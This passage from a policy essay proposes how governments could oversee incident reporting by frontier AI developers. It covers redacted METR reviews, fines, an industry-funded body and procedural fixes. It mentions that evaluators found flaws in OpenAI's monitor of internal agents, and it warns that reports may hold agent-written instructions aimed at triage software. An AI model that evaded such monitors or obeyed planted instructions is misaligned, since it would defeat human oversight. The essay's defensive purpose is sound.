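METR's wider study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can hide. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

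Anthropic's reason is serious, because the redacted details might speed up the kind of research that worries METR. It justifies withholding the evidence from competitors and the public, but not from a government office with secure storage. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs a call for Congress to subpoena the full report. A standing right for regulators to read what the evaluator read would be simpler and would not depend on a political fight each time.

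METR also worked with Anthropic's permission and mostly used Anthropic's data. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

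So METR mainly reviewed the company's evidence rather than gathering its own. It could notice that the public report contained less than the private one, but it would have had much more trouble detecting errors in the underlying figures.

For this kind of review, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's time, and held about 15 interviews. California's two proposed employees could do fewer than four such reviews a year, even if they did nothing else and took no holidays. The state should reserve these reviews for the largest developers or for reports that look doubtful.

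Lighter reviews take less work but find less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review, relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they are unlikely to notice facts the company left out. They can still improve a report. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, it published an original and an updated review and expected the company to revise the public version accordingly.

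Evaluators can also test the systems meant to detect incidents. METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. This may be the most useful kind of evaluation for a regulator, because it can show whether a year without incident reports means that there were no incidents or that the company could not have detected them.

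### Penalties, protection and feedback

California's fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that face them. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the smallest the state can fine, and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion. The EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $600 million for the larger developer.

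Suppose a company thinks officials have a one in five chance of discovering an incident it hides. A $1 million fine for hiding it then costs the company $200,000 on average. If reporting the incident would add $5 million to its expected legal bills, the fine gives it little reason to report. The example leaves out honest managers, bad publicity and employees who might talk, all of which may matter more than the fine. But other developers' lawyers will have noticed that California sued OpenAI after it disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

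A larger fine for concealment would help, as would better treatment for companies that come forward. A regulator could promise not to fine a developer over a failure in its procedures if the developer reported the incident on time, kept the evidence and repaired the fault. The promise should cover only regulatory fines, so that victims could still sue. SB 53 already has a modest protection of this kind, which exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This should make companies less afraid to send an early report that turns out to be wrong.

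Clear rules may matter as much as large fines. Wei and Heim cite research which found that US state laws requiring companies to report data breaches reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. Car makers also exploited vague rules. One denied that a defect affected safety and later recalled cars for the same defect. A phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves AI developers at least as much room for interpretation.

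Reporters also need to see that somebody uses what they send. NASA regularly sends hazard warnings back to the aviation industry, while the railroad companies that left its rail programme saw little benefit from it. ESMA's messages to firms about their own errors probably did more to improve derivatives data than fines did. An AI office should reply to every report within a few weeks with questions or corrections, and warn other developers when the cause could affect them. Such a warning could describe a misconfigured test environment without naming the company that used it.

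### An industry-funded body

Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the developers and supervised by a government agency, that could pay market wages. Its model is FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and the companies' safety staff could help write the audit rules.

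An obvious objection is that the companies would control the body. According to the proposal, any form of regulation faces this danger, and a formal body would at least replace opaque lobbying with a public process. That is true, but the danger is greater here than at FINRA, which oversees thousands of firms. With only five equal members, each would supply a fifth of the budget and could threaten to leave. The members are also direct competitors, and would have to entrust details of their worst failures to a body partly run by their rivals.

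An industry body would be better suited to keeping the lists of model codes, maintaining the form and training the people who fill it in. These jobs need technical knowledge, and all the members would benefit if they were done well. DTCC's good records of credit default swaps are a precedent. Public officials should decide which incidents companies must report and whether a company has broken the rules. Legislators could help the public office pay its experts more by charging developers a fee, sending the money to the office and exempting a few technical posts from normal pay limits.

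### AI tools for a small office

Developers will probably file few enough incident reports for an official to read them without software. Software would help more with reports from the public, which could arrive in the thousands after a well-known incident, and with the logs and deployment records behind a developer's report. A language model could group reports that seem to describe the same event, translate them, find contradictions between the fields a developer filled in and its written account, and draft questions for an official to send. CSET also suggests collecting some technical information automatically, which could save developers from typing in details such as which version was running.

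The office has to know how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the public sends 2,020 reports in a year and 20 of them describe something serious. A tool that catches 90 percent of the serious reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 18 serious reports and 100 others. At ten minutes each, staff could read those 118 in about 20 hours, compared with 337 hours for all 2,020. But the two serious reports the tool missed would be among the 1,902 that nobody read.

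Staff are unlikely to find the mistake by reading a random sample of the reports that the tool did not flag. If they check 200, they have only about a one in five chance of finding either missed report. It would be better to add 50 invented serious reports to the tool's input, without labelling them as tests, and count how many it flags. The office should repeat this test whenever it changes the model or the instructions, and include kinds of failure that are new to the tool.

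The best models belong to the companies that file the reports, a problem that derivatives supervisors do not have. An office that used Claude to assess Anthropic's incidents, or sent them to OpenAI's servers, would be relying on an interested party and might expose one company's secrets to another. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Such models are somewhat weaker, but sorting reports does not require the strongest model.

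Reports may also contain text that an AI agent wrote, including instructions to whatever software reads it. The tool should therefore not be able to send messages, close a case or change the original report.

### Five procedural fixes

Governments could adopt several of the fixes made to derivatives reporting without creating a new institution. The costs below are rough judgements for an office that expects tens of incident reports and thousands of deployment records a year.

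| Fix | Likely cost | Fault it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validation at entry** | A few weeks of programming, then maintenance | Blank fields, impossible dates, unknown model codes | Strong for errors of form; it cannot detect a plausible falsehood |
| **Pilot before launch** | A few days for each developer and several weeks for the office | Unclear definitions, systems that do not connect | Good, but mostly from launches that went wrong |
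| **Named user for every field** | A few meetings before launch | Fields that nobody needs | Weak; sensible, but largely untested |
| **Scheduled removal of unused fields** | A short review every two or three years | Forms that only ever grow | Limited; one US swap-reporting scheme ended this way |
| **Published quality figures** | A few days a year | Errors that nobody has a reason to fix | Moderate; EU data improved, but other causes contributed |

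The evidence is strongest for validation, because weak checks let faulty records into both the early US swap data and the EU's reports of technology incidents. But an incident office can't turn away an urgent notice over a missing code, so it should accept every notice at once, flag the faults and give the developer two days to correct them.

A pilot should test the whole process, from the developer submitting a report to the other authorities receiving it. Each developer could report the same three past incidents, and the offices could then check whether they received the same facts and recognised the reports as describing the same events. Cal OES has reason to want a pilot after the problems with its new emergency call system. It had begun to move calls from 23 of about 450 dispatch centres to the system when reports emerged of outages and of lost or misrouted calls. It paused the project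 in late 2024 and now expects to finish in 2030, eight years late. The state has spent $456.6 million on the system since 2019. Starting with 23 centres did at least keep the other centres' voice calls off the new system.

Naming a user means writing down, next to each field, which official will use the answer and for what. If no official volunteers to use a field, it is removed before launch. This takes so little effort that weak evidence is enough to justify it. The method favours questions that officials already have, so the form should keep its written account even if no one can predict what officials will learn from it.

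Removing fields on a schedule needs more care. A field that has been empty for three years might be useless, or it might be there to record deaths and nobody died in that time. The office should decide whether to keep a field based on whether an official would act on an answer, not on how often the field is filled in. Removing a field also breaks comparisons over time, so the office should record when and why it did so. The CFTC's large-trader reports for commodity swaps had a clause that allowed the agency to end them, but the agency still took 15 years to do it. Removal would be faster if each field lapsed on a fixed date unless the office renewed it.

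Publishing figures on report quality is harder with few developers than with 184,000 counterparties. If only two companies filed reports in a year and the office said that half were late, anyone who knew of both incidents could probably guess which company was at fault. Percentages would also vary widely, since one late report out of four is 25 percent and two are 50 percent. The office could publish counts of late reports, unanswered questions and unclosed investigations over several years. It should also publish figures on its own work, including how long it took to reply to developers and how many reports it had not yet read.
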